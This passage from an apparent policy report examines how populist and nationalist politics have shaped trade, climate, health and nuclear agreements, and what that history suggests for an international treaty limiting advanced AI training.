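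The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Carnegie, Clark and Kaya's draft *Covert Participation* (2021) put it at around 50 percent, using statements from 99 countries. The draft also reported that populist governments completed more of the IMF's regular reviews of members' economies, which require long private consultations. But populists may come to power when economies are in trouble and governments have more to discuss with the IMF, which is hard to adjust for fully.

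The IMF also has more to offer a populist government than an AI inspectorate would. The IMF provides loans and technical advice, while an inspectorate would mainly impose restrictions, along with some assurance that rivals were restricted too. The closest AI parallel to the IMF is a confidential channel for reporting accidents. A government could denounce global AI rules in public and still report the escape of one of its own AI systems to a rival, because its voters would not see the report and the rival's reply might help it contain the damage.

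Stricter agreements are harder to keep quiet. Foreign inspectors at a data center in Texas would attract attention, and Congress would have to pass laws before the inspectors could arrive. Hawks also lose their advantage at home when they cooperate privately, because they cannot reassure skeptical senators with a deal that nobody sees.

### Missing and unreliable data

The information populist governments fail to report may matter more for AI than their public statements. A chip register and the yearly reports that Scher and colleagues propose would both depend, at least at first, on states' own declarations.

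In *Global Governance under Populism*, Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) counted how many of 252 health, energy and environmental indicators were missing from the World Bank's main database for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. When a populist took office, three or four more indicators went missing. The increase was small, but it appeared only where the World Bank relied on figures straight from governments. Populism made no clear difference where outsiders estimated or filled in the numbers, and no difference to other data, which are mostly economic.

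One test of accuracy compared the greenhouse gas emissions that developed countries must report to the UN every year with independent estimates by European researchers. The gap between the two was about 25 percent wider under populist governments. The errors did not consistently make emissions look lower, so outright cheating is an unlikely explanation. Populist leaders often cut research budgets and replace experts with loyalists, which probably makes the remaining agencies' measurements less accurate.

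Honest errors can ruin verification because they make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a country declares a million H100 chips, and outside estimates normally differ from its declarations by 4 percent, or 40,000 chips. If the gap grows to 50,000, inspectors can't tell whether the extra 10,000 chips are a clerical mistake or a secret project. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the training limit in their draft treaty in little more than a day.

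These numbers are invented, and extending the argument from emissions to chips is a large step. AI companies would hold most of the relevant data, and a populist who regards them as a corrupt elite may be eager to make them disclose it, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would. But that bill would send the data to the US Department of Energy, and a senator who supports that may still refuse to share even a summary with the Chinese government or an international body.

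The link between populism and missing data remained when Carnegie, Clark and Zucker accounted for how nationalist each government's ideology was, which also helps separate populism from nationalism. Populist governments might therefore report unreliably even if they have little interest in the nation, and nationalist governments that respect their own scientists might still report reliably. The study is observational, so other changes that accompany populist governments could explain part of the result.

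Reporting recovered within about three years after populists left office. That may be soon enough for many health statistics, but a paused American AI company could lose its lead long before then. An AI agreement would do better to rely on evidence that governments do not produce, such as chip makers' sales records, satellite images and inspectors' counts. Collecting this evidence would require more intrusion at the start, when nationalists would be most likely to object.

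An inspectorate would also need competent staff. In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) argue that populist leaders prefer to fill posts at international organizations with political appointees, partly to control bodies they distrust. An inspector chosen for loyalty might miss a violation that a chip engineer would catch, or might notice it and decide not to report it.

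### The price of leaving

Governments that leave treaties lose some cooperation later. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* covers every multilateral treaty registered with the UN from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. Since one exit can lead to others, the study focuses on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years than they otherwise would have. Countries outside the treaty did not react similarly, even though they also knew about the exit. Schmidt infers that leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the affected partners more than its general reputation. France's allies knew in advance that it would leave a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, but they were still angry and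 tried to punish it.

Part of the effect could come from quarrels that began before the exit and would have reduced cooperation anyway. Comparing members with outsiders controls for worldwide trends but not for disputes among the members. Still, the effect was larger when an exit attracted more attention, as one would expect if the exit itself did harm. Departures from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects, and leaving a compute agreement would probably do the same.

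A nationalist leader may be willing to accept 8 percent fewer agreements over seven years. Some would welcome the drop, and much of it would come under later presidents. Leaving an AI treaty with many members would have worse consequences for a country than leaving one between the US and China alone, because more countries would feel betrayed. Earlier exits may already be making new agreements harder for the US to reach. China belongs to the WHO and the Paris Agreement, so it is among the partners that Schmidt would expect to be warier of new agreements with Washington.

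### Sovereignty and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

The recent dispute over pandemic rules shows that governments can keep raising sovereignty objections even to a text written to address them. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to improve preparation for outbreaks and share vaccines more fairly. Slovakia, under the populist prime minister Robert Fico, insisted on a vote in committee, where 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against and 11 abstained. Italy, under Meloni, abstained, citing national sovereignty. The US took no part because Trump had ordered it out of the WHO that January and stopped negotiating.

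The US also rejected changes to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to watch for and report dangerous outbreaks. WHO members had agreed in 2024 to amendments that would bind any country that did not reject them in time. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio did so in July 2025, a day before the deadline. They said the changes would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, and Kennedy warned of censorship.

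The objection about lockdowns is wrong. The regulations define the WHO's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice, and the amendments kept that definition. The Pandemic Agreement states even more explicitly that nothing in it gives the WHO's secretariat authority to change national laws or to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

Kennedy's worry about censorship has some basis in the text, because the amendments list dealing with misinformation among the abilities countries must develop. They leave the methods to each government, so they neither require censorship nor forbid it. Critics could also fairly object that the amendments can bind a country without a vote in its legislature if its government doesn't reject them, although the American rejection shows how easily a government can refuse.

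Other objections concerned money more than authority. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that. Members left the details to an annex, which they had to finish before countries could sign. A nationalist who thinks a country's factories should serve its own people first would object to this provision whatever the agreement said about sovereignty.

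An AI treaty would be harder to defend against critics than the Pandemic Agreement was. The drafters of the Pandemic Agreement could truthfully write that it gave nobody the power to issue orders, and opponents still accused the WHO of seeking that power. A treaty to halt superintelligence could not offer that assurance, because its purpose would be to stop companies from training certain systems, even if a later government wanted to allow it. Its supporters would have to defend the loss of national authority openly, perhaps by pointing out that China would lose the same authority.

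Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American absence may have helped the other countries agree on the Pandemic Agreement, since their views were closer to one another's. Those countries could protect most of the world's people without the US, though with less money and expertise. An AI treaty without the US, however, would leave out the companies that build the most capable systems.

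## What happened when populists opposed trade and climate agreements?

In January 2017 Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve countries, and the other eleven went ahead without the United States, as other countries later did with the Pandemic Agreement. Populists have fought trade and climate agreements for decades, with very different results. They stopped the TPP in the US, but they helped pass the agreement that replaced NAFTA, the North American trade deal that many of them hated. Comparing these cases gives some idea of which AI agreements might survive similar opposition.

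### Stopping the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The TPP would have tied the US more closely to Japan and ten other countries around the Pacific. By the summer of 2016, both main presidential candidates opposed it. Rogers (2016), in *Lame-Duck Prospects Fading for Pacific Trade Pact*, described an unusual alliance of left and right that also included the runners-up, Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. Despite protests from the major business federations, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton both argued that the agreement would benefit other countries' workers over American ones.

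Only a year earlier, Congress had passed a law promising trade agreements a vote without amendments, so approval of the TPP had seemed possible, but the campaign ended that prospect. In July 2016 the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said the political climate had made passage virtually impossible (Kane 2016, *Obama’s trade agenda losing critical support as McConnell calls TPP passage unlikely*). House Speaker Paul Ryan saw "no point in bringing up an agreement only to defeat it" (quoted in Toyo Keizai, *Lame Duck Ratification Vote Unlikely*). After the election, McConnell and the incoming Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, both ruled out a vote before Barack Obama left office (PBS, *Obama administration acknowledges Pacific trade deal dead*). Trump therefore withdrew from an agreement that Congress had already refused to consider.

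The opponents did not agree on a replacement. According to Daily Kos' *TPP Likely Will Not Get a Vote in 2016* (2016), Schumer said that American trade policy was not working but rejected Trump's idea of abandoning existing trade agreements. Republican leaders wanted Obama to renegotiate parts of the TPP. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, wanted longer protection from competition for makers of biologic drugs, which come from living organisms. House Democrats later insisted on removing that kind of protection from the next agreement, so no single revision of the TPP could have satisfied both them and Hatch.

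Populists who opposed trade and climate agreements didn't need a common plan, because a coalition can block an agreement without one. Sanders and Bannon agree about AI companies but disagree about China, so they could probably defeat a weak AI agreement together more easily than they could write a strong one.

Hostility to China did not save the TPP either. China was not a member, and Obama promoted the agreement as a way to keep Beijing from writing the rules of trade in Asia. That gave nationalists worried mainly about China a good reason to support it, but opposition to trade deals and the companies that profit from them was stronger. An AI agreement among American allies could face similar opposition if voters saw it as a favor to the industry.

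The eleven remaining countries concluded a successor agreement that kept most of the TPP's provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. They could do this because a trade agreement benefits whichever countries join it. Japan and Australia gain from lower tariffs on each other's goods whether or not the US takes part, and American exporters are at a disadvantage if it doesn't.

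### How NAFTA's critics got a new agreement

Starting in 1994, NAFTA removed nearly all tariffs between the US, Canada and Mexico. Its opponents warned that companies would move to Mexico and Americans would lose their jobs. A 2016 review by a US government agency found little or no effect on total American employment, but it did find noticeable wage losses in the footwear, textile and plastics industries in some states, which critics on both sides could cite.

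Trump threatened several times to leave NAFTA, began renegotiating it in August 2017 and put tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel and aluminum the following year. His trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, later called those tariffs critical to the success of the talks. The three countries signed the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) in November 2018, but Democrats won control of the House that month and could block it.

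In June 2019 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appointed a group of Democrats to negotiate with the administration for changes on labor, enforcement, the environment and access to medicines. They reached a deal in December, and Mexico and Canada accepted the changes. The House passed the bill to carry out the agreement by 385 votes to 41 on December 19, the day after it impeached Trump. The Senate passed it by 89 to 10 in January 2020, well above the two-thirds majority needed to approve a treaty. LegiScan's *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Implementation Act* lists both roll calls.

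The labor changes won over critics who had helped defeat the TPP. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had opposed the TPP but praised the revised USMCA's quick enforcement and "meaningful penalties" in its *United States Mexico Canada Agreement Implementation Act*. Sanders remained opposed and was one of ten senators who voted no, according to People's World's *Senate approves ‘New NAFTA’ legislation; Sanders and Machinists union still opposed*.

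Left and right also both disliked the tribunals that let foreign investors sue governments outside the national courts. Some members of Congress said the tribunals encouraged companies to move jobs abroad and threatened democratic policymaking. Lighthizer worried that they could overrule the American courts. Other members and the oil industry wanted to keep the tribunals, and some warned that Congress would not approve an agreement without them. The USMCA ended these lawsuits between the US and Canada, limited them between the US and Mexico, and still passed easily. Populists on the left and right can therefore change an agreement despite business opposition when they want the same change.

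The prospect of losing existing trade benefits also helped the NAFTA talks. Leaving NAFTA, as Trump threatened to do, would have ended duty-free trade in North America, and members of Congress warned of "devastating economic consequences," whereas rejecting the TPP would have left trade as it was. This fits Putnam's rule that people accept more deals when they have more to lose without one. Having no AI treaty is like having no TPP, because life goes on as before until something goes wrong. An accident that frightened voters could make the lack of a treaty seem more like losing NAFTA.

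### Inspecting factories

The most unusual part of the revised USMCA deals with individual factories. White & Case's *Congress Approves Legislation to Implement US-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2020), a law firm's guide to the changes, describes how an American union can petition the US government, which asks Mexico to review whether a factory is denying its workers the right to organize and bargain. Mexico has 45 days to fix the problem. If the two governments disagree, a three-member panel chosen by lot can ask to check the facts, possibly by visiting the factory. Mexico may refuse, but the panel considers the refusal when it rules. The US can then withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or penalize its goods. If a company has repeatedly violated workers' rights, the US can block its goods entirely.

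An AI agreement could copy this design and penalize a company whose data center failed an inspection, for example by closing foreign markets to its services. Populists who already distrust AI companies might support this more readily than a penalty on their own country. Penalizing the company would also let governments settle a small violation without accusing each other of breaking the treaty.

But the USMCA's inspections are lopsided. Mexico can complain about an American factory only over rights already covered by an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the American labor regulator. American nationalists thus accepted strong inspections that apply mostly to foreigners. Mexico agreed because it depends heavily on access to the American market. China depends on that market less and would be unlikely to accept American inspectors unless it could send its own.

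House Democrats also fixed two weaknesses that had made earlier agreements hard to enforce. In 2017 an arbitration panel agreed with the US that Guatemala had failed to enforce some of its labor laws, but the US lost the case because the panel did not find that the failures affected trade. The revised USMCA presumes such an effect unless the accused country shows otherwise. It also keeps a country from stopping a case by refusing to appoint panelists. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is weaker here, since either the US or China could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. An AI treaty could at least borrow the presumption, so that a country with undeclared chips would have to prove that their purpose was harmless.

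### An agreement its own author would not renew

The USMCA remained insecure despite its large majorities. Trump's negotiators had wanted the agreement to expire after five years unless he chose to continue it. Canada and Mexico objected that this would discourage investment, and the three countries settled on a sixteen-year term with a review after six. In 2025 Trump again put tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel and aluminum. At the review on July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the USMCA, but the US refused to renew it "in its current form," according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026).

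The USMCA stays in force until 2036, with annual reviews, unless the countries agree to extend it. The administration complained of the agreement's shortcomings and of American trade deficits (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and afterward described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back." He said the US had "fundamentally changed its trade objectives" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026).

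The US has not always complied with the USMCA either. In December 2022, while Joe Biden was president, a dispute panel ruled against the American method of calculating how much of a car is North American. As of June 2026, the three countries had not resolved the dispute. This is some evidence that presidents who are not populists also neglect such rulings.

A nationalist president can thus win approval for an agreement and still treat it as a starting point for further demands. Regular reviews make such an agreement easier to sell at home because they keep one generation from permanently binding the next. They would be riskier in an AI agreement, because a government that expects the agreement to lapse has a reason to prepare for that in secret, whereas a factory owner who fears that the USMCA will lapse can delay an investment.

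### What populists do to trade in general

The US may be unusual, so it helps to look at more countries. In *Populists in Power*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2024) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers among about 1,500 leaders of 60 countries between 1900 and 2020. For each populist government, they combined other countries into a comparison whose record matched the country's before the populist took office. They estimated the populist's effect from the gap that opened between the two afterward.

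After populists took power, tariffs were higher than in the twins, and trade and financial flows with other countries were lower. Tariffs often still fell under populists, as they did worldwide, but by less. Left-wing and right-wing populists did similar damage to economic growth. After 15 years, output was more than 10 percent lower than in the twins.

The method cannot fully separate the effect of the leaders from that of the voters who chose them. If an economic crisis turns a country against trade, any government might keep tariffs high, populist or not. A government can also set tariffs alone, so the results don't show whether populists keep the agreements they sign. A populist could raise average tariffs and still negotiate an agreement like the USMCA.

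Funke and colleagues also find that countries that have had a populist government are likely to have another, and that in half of those with repeated populist rule, power passed from the left to the right or the other way around. An AI agreement meant to last decades might therefore have to survive one populist who thinks it favors the companies and another who thinks it favors foreigners.

### From Byrd-Hagel to Kyoto

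Climate negotiators faced a nationalist objection before populists took it up. The 1992 UN climate convention asked rich countries to act first because they then produced two-thirds of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, excluding deforestation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate binding limits for rich countries, with no new commitments for developing ones.

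On July 25, 1997, American senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. They declared that the US should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution was non-binding, but 65 senators sponsored it, according to the Congressional Record (1997).

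The sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) included conservatives such as Jesse Helms and liberals such as Carl Levin and Carol Moseley-Braun. They could agree because the resolution argued that exempting China, India, Mexico and Brazil from emissions limits would both cost Americans jobs and fail to stop climate change, since developing countries' emissions were rising quickly. A senator who wanted strong climate action could support it as a demand for a better treaty, while another could support it in the hope of having no treaty.

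The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 failed this test. It would have required the US to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7 percent below their 1990 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, while China had no limit. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Other countries brought it into force in 2005. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and its environment minister argued that Kyoto could not work without the US and China.

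The Bush administration wanted an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol in which China and other large developing countries also made commitments and reported on them, according to Columbia Law School. It ran out of time, and it probably lacked the credibility on climate change to draw other countries away from Kyoto. An American president who had dismissed AI risks as a hoax could have similar trouble convincing other countries that a treaty proposal was sincere, just as hawks struggle to convince a rival that their offers are sincere.

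### Two exits from Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 addressed much of the Senate's objection. Every country, including China, makes a climate pledge and reports on its progress, though each decides for itself how much to promise. Trump still withdrew the United States. When he announced the first exit in 2017, he complained that China could increase its emissions for another 13 years.

That complaint had some basis, because Paris required every country to make a pledge but did not require equal cuts. Still, the senators' resolution seems to have had little to do with Trump's decision. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Biniaz (2018), a former State Department climate lawyer, wrote that the resolution had influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations, but found no sign that it played a role when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in Paris. If the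 main obstacle had been how developing countries were treated, they should at least have discussed whether Paris, which went some way to address that, had gone far enough.

Other opponents still applied the old test. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any later climate agreement that violated the resolution should meet the same fate as Kyoto. Negotiators can satisfy people who raise an objection as a condition for agreement, but no change in the text will satisfy those who use the same objection to refuse every agreement.

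Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and Biden rejoined in February 2021. No other country followed the US out, according to *International climate policy after Paris*. The members kept working while Trump was in office and completed most of the agreement's detailed guidelines by its third year, according to Biniaz's *The Paris Agreement at Three Years Old*.

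Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement in January 2025. A year later he announced that the US would also leave the 1992 climate convention, a step that many had considered unnecessary after the withdrawal from Paris, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). The decision went beyond objections to the terms of Paris, since the Senate had approved the convention and it set no binding limits on American emissions.

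The agreement has survived, but Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) judged in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* that its members' pledges and results still fell short, even though they had put most of its framework into operation. Global emissions also kept rising after Paris, though more slowly than in the decade before 2010. Some of this shortfall would probably have occurred even with the US as a member, because Paris lets every member choose an easy target.

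Populist governments also tend to perform worse on the environment at home. *Why populism may facilitate non-state actors' access to international environmental institutions* (Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer, 2022) cites increasingly consistent evidence that populist leaders weaken environmental policy and its results. Its main example is Jair Bolsonaro, who cut back enforcement of Brazil's environmental laws and withdrew the country's offer to host the 2019 UN climate conference. Brazil still sent a delegation, though a smaller one, when the conference moved to Madrid. Emissions are only one part of environmental performance, so this research supports a general warning about populists' policies better than a precise estimate of their effect on the climate.

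### Letting outsiders in

Environmental agreements involving more populist governments are nevertheless more likely to give groups outside government, such as charities, business associations and companies, a formal right to attend meetings. Böhmelt and colleagues found this association in a study of 88 agreements. They paired each agreement with the countries that had negotiated and ratified it, which gave 408 pairs, and used expert ratings of how populist each governing party was.

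The estimated chance that the agreement gave outsiders access was about 28 percent for the least populist governments and nearly 60 percent for the most populist. Hostility to elites seemed to explain the difference more than praise of the people did, and the result held for both left-wing and right-wing populists.

Böhmelt and colleagues think populists want to weaken established officials and experts by bringing in their own supporters. Brazil's delegation to the 2021 climate conference included agribusiness and industry lobbyists, and Russia's included representatives of Gazprom and other large companies. Greece's left-wing populist government brought left-wing academics in 2018. So including more people from outside government in delegations may not lead to more protection for the environment.

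The evidence for that motive is weak. The ratings describe the government in power when a country ratified the agreement, and a different government may have negotiated it. Populists may simply be more willing to join agreements that already admit outsiders. The study also leaves out governments that refused to ratify. Its 408 pairs come from only 88 agreements, so they provide less independent evidence than 408 separate agreements would.

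Even so, giving outsiders access could make an AI agreement more acceptable to some critics. Böhmelt and colleagues cite earlier research finding that countries are more likely to ratify treaties that give outsiders more access. Unions, churches and parents' groups could attend meetings, and perhaps file complaints, as unions can under the USMCA. That would answer the charge that distant officials were deciding everything. But a populist government friendly to the AI industry could use the same access to send AI companies, which would gain most from weak rules. An agreement could reduce this danger by letting outsiders observe and complain but not vote or see confidential reports.

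### Which conditions carry over to AI?

The table compares the outcomes of these agreements and three features that seem to have affected what their American opponents could achieve.

| Agreement | Were obligations equal? | Who would judge compliance? | What did American critics want in common? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | No, developing countries had no limits | An international committee | Limits on developing countries | Others went ahead, and Canada later left |
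| TPP | Mostly, but China was outside it | Arbitration panels | To stop it | The other eleven went ahead |
| USMCA | Mostly, but labor inspections fell mainly on Mexico | Arbitration panels | Stronger labor rules, fewer investor lawsuits | Congress passed it, but Trump later declined to renew it |
| Paris Agreement | Every country made a pledge, but chose its own | Experts who cannot punish anyone | Little, since most opponents were Republicans | The US left twice, and nearly everyone else stayed |

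Four cases are too few to tell which feature mattered most. The USMCA, for example, had critics with shared demands, but it also involved two partners that could hardly refuse, and it replaced an agreement that Trump was threatening to end.

Equal obligations would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. A treaty that stopped American companies while exempting China would meet the same objection that united 95 senators, and would also raise fears that China would overtake the US. Setting the same ceiling on training in both countries would avoid this. China could still call that unfair, much as developing countries did with climate limits, because an equal ceiling would preserve the American lead. Any concession to China to offset that lead would revive the Senate's objection.

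The senators' other condition would be harder to meet. They opposed climate agreements that would seriously harm the American economy, even if every country accepted the same limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would hurt industry and financial markets. Supporters of a strict AI treaty would have to persuade senators that an AI disaster would do far more harm than the treaty, an argument of the kind climate negotiators failed to win. A narrower agreement on testing or accidents would meet this condition easily.

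Leaving out a powerful international body does not seem to be enough to make populists accept an agreement. Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement twice, although it had no court or penalties. Congress approved the USMCA by a large majority, although it gave arbitration panels real power over factories. Delegating power to an international body seems to provoke less opposition when voters can see that it helps them enforce something they want against others. An AI inspectorate would also monitor Americans, so its supporters could not rely on that appeal alone. A bilateral agreement may be simpler to negotiate and explain, but it could still face new American demands, as the USMCA did with only three members.

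Shared positive demands look more promising. American critics of AI companies on the left and right already agree on testing and on ways to shut systems down. Congress could ask a president to put those demands into an agreement with China, as House Democrats put labor enforcement into Trump's trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. It would need to ask before the text was final. Mexico and Canada accepted changes a year after signing because they needed the agreement, but China might respond to a late American demand by walking away or adding demands of its own.

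AI differs most from trade and climate when other countries go ahead without the objector. Suppose a country with 15 percent of the world's emissions stays out of a climate agreement and the others cut theirs by a fifth. If the outsider's emissions don't change, the world's emissions still fall by 17 percent. The members get most of what they wanted, although the outsider benefits without cutting its own emissions.

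If the US stays out of a halt to superintelligence, the leading companies would continue as before even if the other members stopped all their own work. If China stays out, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the US and its allies could stop for perhaps six months before a Chinese developer caught up. A country that stays out of a trade agreement loses customers to the members, but one that stays out of an AI halt gains on them, so other countries would be tempted to do the same.

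Without the US or China, other countries could still test the AI systems that companies sell to them, share accident reports and prepare for cyberattacks. Some also have leverage over the leading developers, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Using that leverage against the US would be dangerous for countries that rely on American military protection, and Taiwan would be especially unlikely to try it.

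A short withdrawal could also do more damage to an AI halt than to a climate agreement. The first time the US left the Paris Agreement, it was formally outside for only about three and a half months, and other members could welcome it back without having lost much. A country that left an AI halt for that long could train a forbidden system, and rejoining would not undo what it had learned.

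## What did nationalism do to earlier technology agreements?

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, warned a United Nations commission that a country could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing an international atomic plant. Supporters of an AI halt similarly worry that a member could leave for a few months and train a forbidden system. Trade and climate negotiators rarely face that danger, so earlier technology agreements may be a better guide to AI. Governments failed to put nuclear energy under international control after the Second World War, and the US ended nuclear cooperation with even its closest ally. But half a century later governments agreed on a treaty about genetically modified crops, which more than 170 parties have joined, though the US has not. Sovereignty was a major theme in both negotiations.

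### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, proposed giving the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to a UN agency. The committee's advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop countries from using civilian plants to make weapons. The agency would therefore own the uranium mines and the plants that could produce bomb material. It would spread its plants across several countries so no country would hold them all if the system broke down.

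International ownership would also have made inspection easier. Only the agency could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, so inspectors could have treated any national plant of that kind as a violation without working out what it was for. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues bans all training runs above a fixed size for a similar reason.

Harry Truman chose Baruch to present the American proposal largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). This was an early attempt to win skeptics' consent by sending someone they trusted. But Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and made its plan tougher. Truman soon regretted appointing him.

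In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no country should be able to use its UN veto to escape punishment. He dismissed objections about "narrow sovereignty" as "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation." Under the plan, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

The order of the steps favored the US. A survey of uranium deposits would come early, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the US still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said the US wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue.

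Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. That would have disarmed the US before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to AI treaties that depend on Chinese courts applies equally to Gromyko's proposal.

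On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

### The veto, inspection and the American monopoly

The veto attracted the most attention but probably mattered least. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war, and a veto could not stop them. Baruch had publicly emphasized the issue so much that he had little room to compromise. The vetoes in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues could also become a symbol for nationalists, though they would have more practical effect.

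Inspection was a much harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the US enough information about Soviet weapons work without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But his approval may have been tactical, since a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

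The American monopoly on atomic bombs also made a deal less attractive to the US. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power over Moscow. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American planners also overestimated their own arsenal, assuming in a January 1946 military plan that 196 bombs were available when the US had about seven.

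Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Besides inspection and the monopoly, the two countries were quarreling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had penetrated the American program. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power.

American nationalism therefore probably made the offer worse without deciding the outcome. A less conservative envoy might have avoided the fight over the veto and offered a fairer sequence of steps, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, and adds that what they surrender in arms control is largely symbolic. That underestimates what Stalin would have given up, because the Americans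 would have known how to build more bombs even after destroying theirs, while his scientists were still learning.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers apply nuclear history to AI, reports a related lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it makes one country's technological lead permanent. An AI treaty would be especially open to this objection if it required China to declare its data centers before the US accepted any limits.

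### The McMahon Act

Nationalism did clearer damage to cooperation between allies. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. In November 1945 Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. But most American policymakers did not know about the 1944 agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had kept secret.

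The US *Atomic Energy Act* of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, created a civilian commission that would own all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and nearly all the plants that made it. The act banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Anyone who gave away restricted data intending to injure the US could face the death penalty.

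The bill originally offered some international exchange of scientific information, but it became harsher on its way through Congress, according to Andrew Brown in a history published by Harvard's Belfer Center. Early in 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British atomic scientist, increased demand for secrecy. Many Americans also believed there was a single "atomic secret" that foreigners could steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial.

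The law did leave room for a treaty, because any later agreement that the Senate or Congress approved would override conflicting parts of it. But Britain could not end the cutoff on its own, because international safeguards depended on an agreement that the Soviet Union would also have to accept. Under Sanders's proposed ban on AI hardware exports, by contrast, a country could end its own cutoff without waiting for others to agree.

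The act also put the technology under government ownership, one of the options that Hawley and Blumenthal's AI testing bill would require officials to study. Public ownership kept private companies from building bombs for profit, but it did not make the government more willing to give them up. The debate over the law also took up the time of scientists who might otherwise have campaigned for international control, and it led Republicans to ally with the military, which opposed such control.

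### Britain builds its own

Britain tested an atomic bomb on October 3, 1952. The dates suggest that it would probably have built one even without the McMahon Act. Three weeks after Hiroshima, Prime Minister Clement Attlee told colleagues that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. His ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the act.

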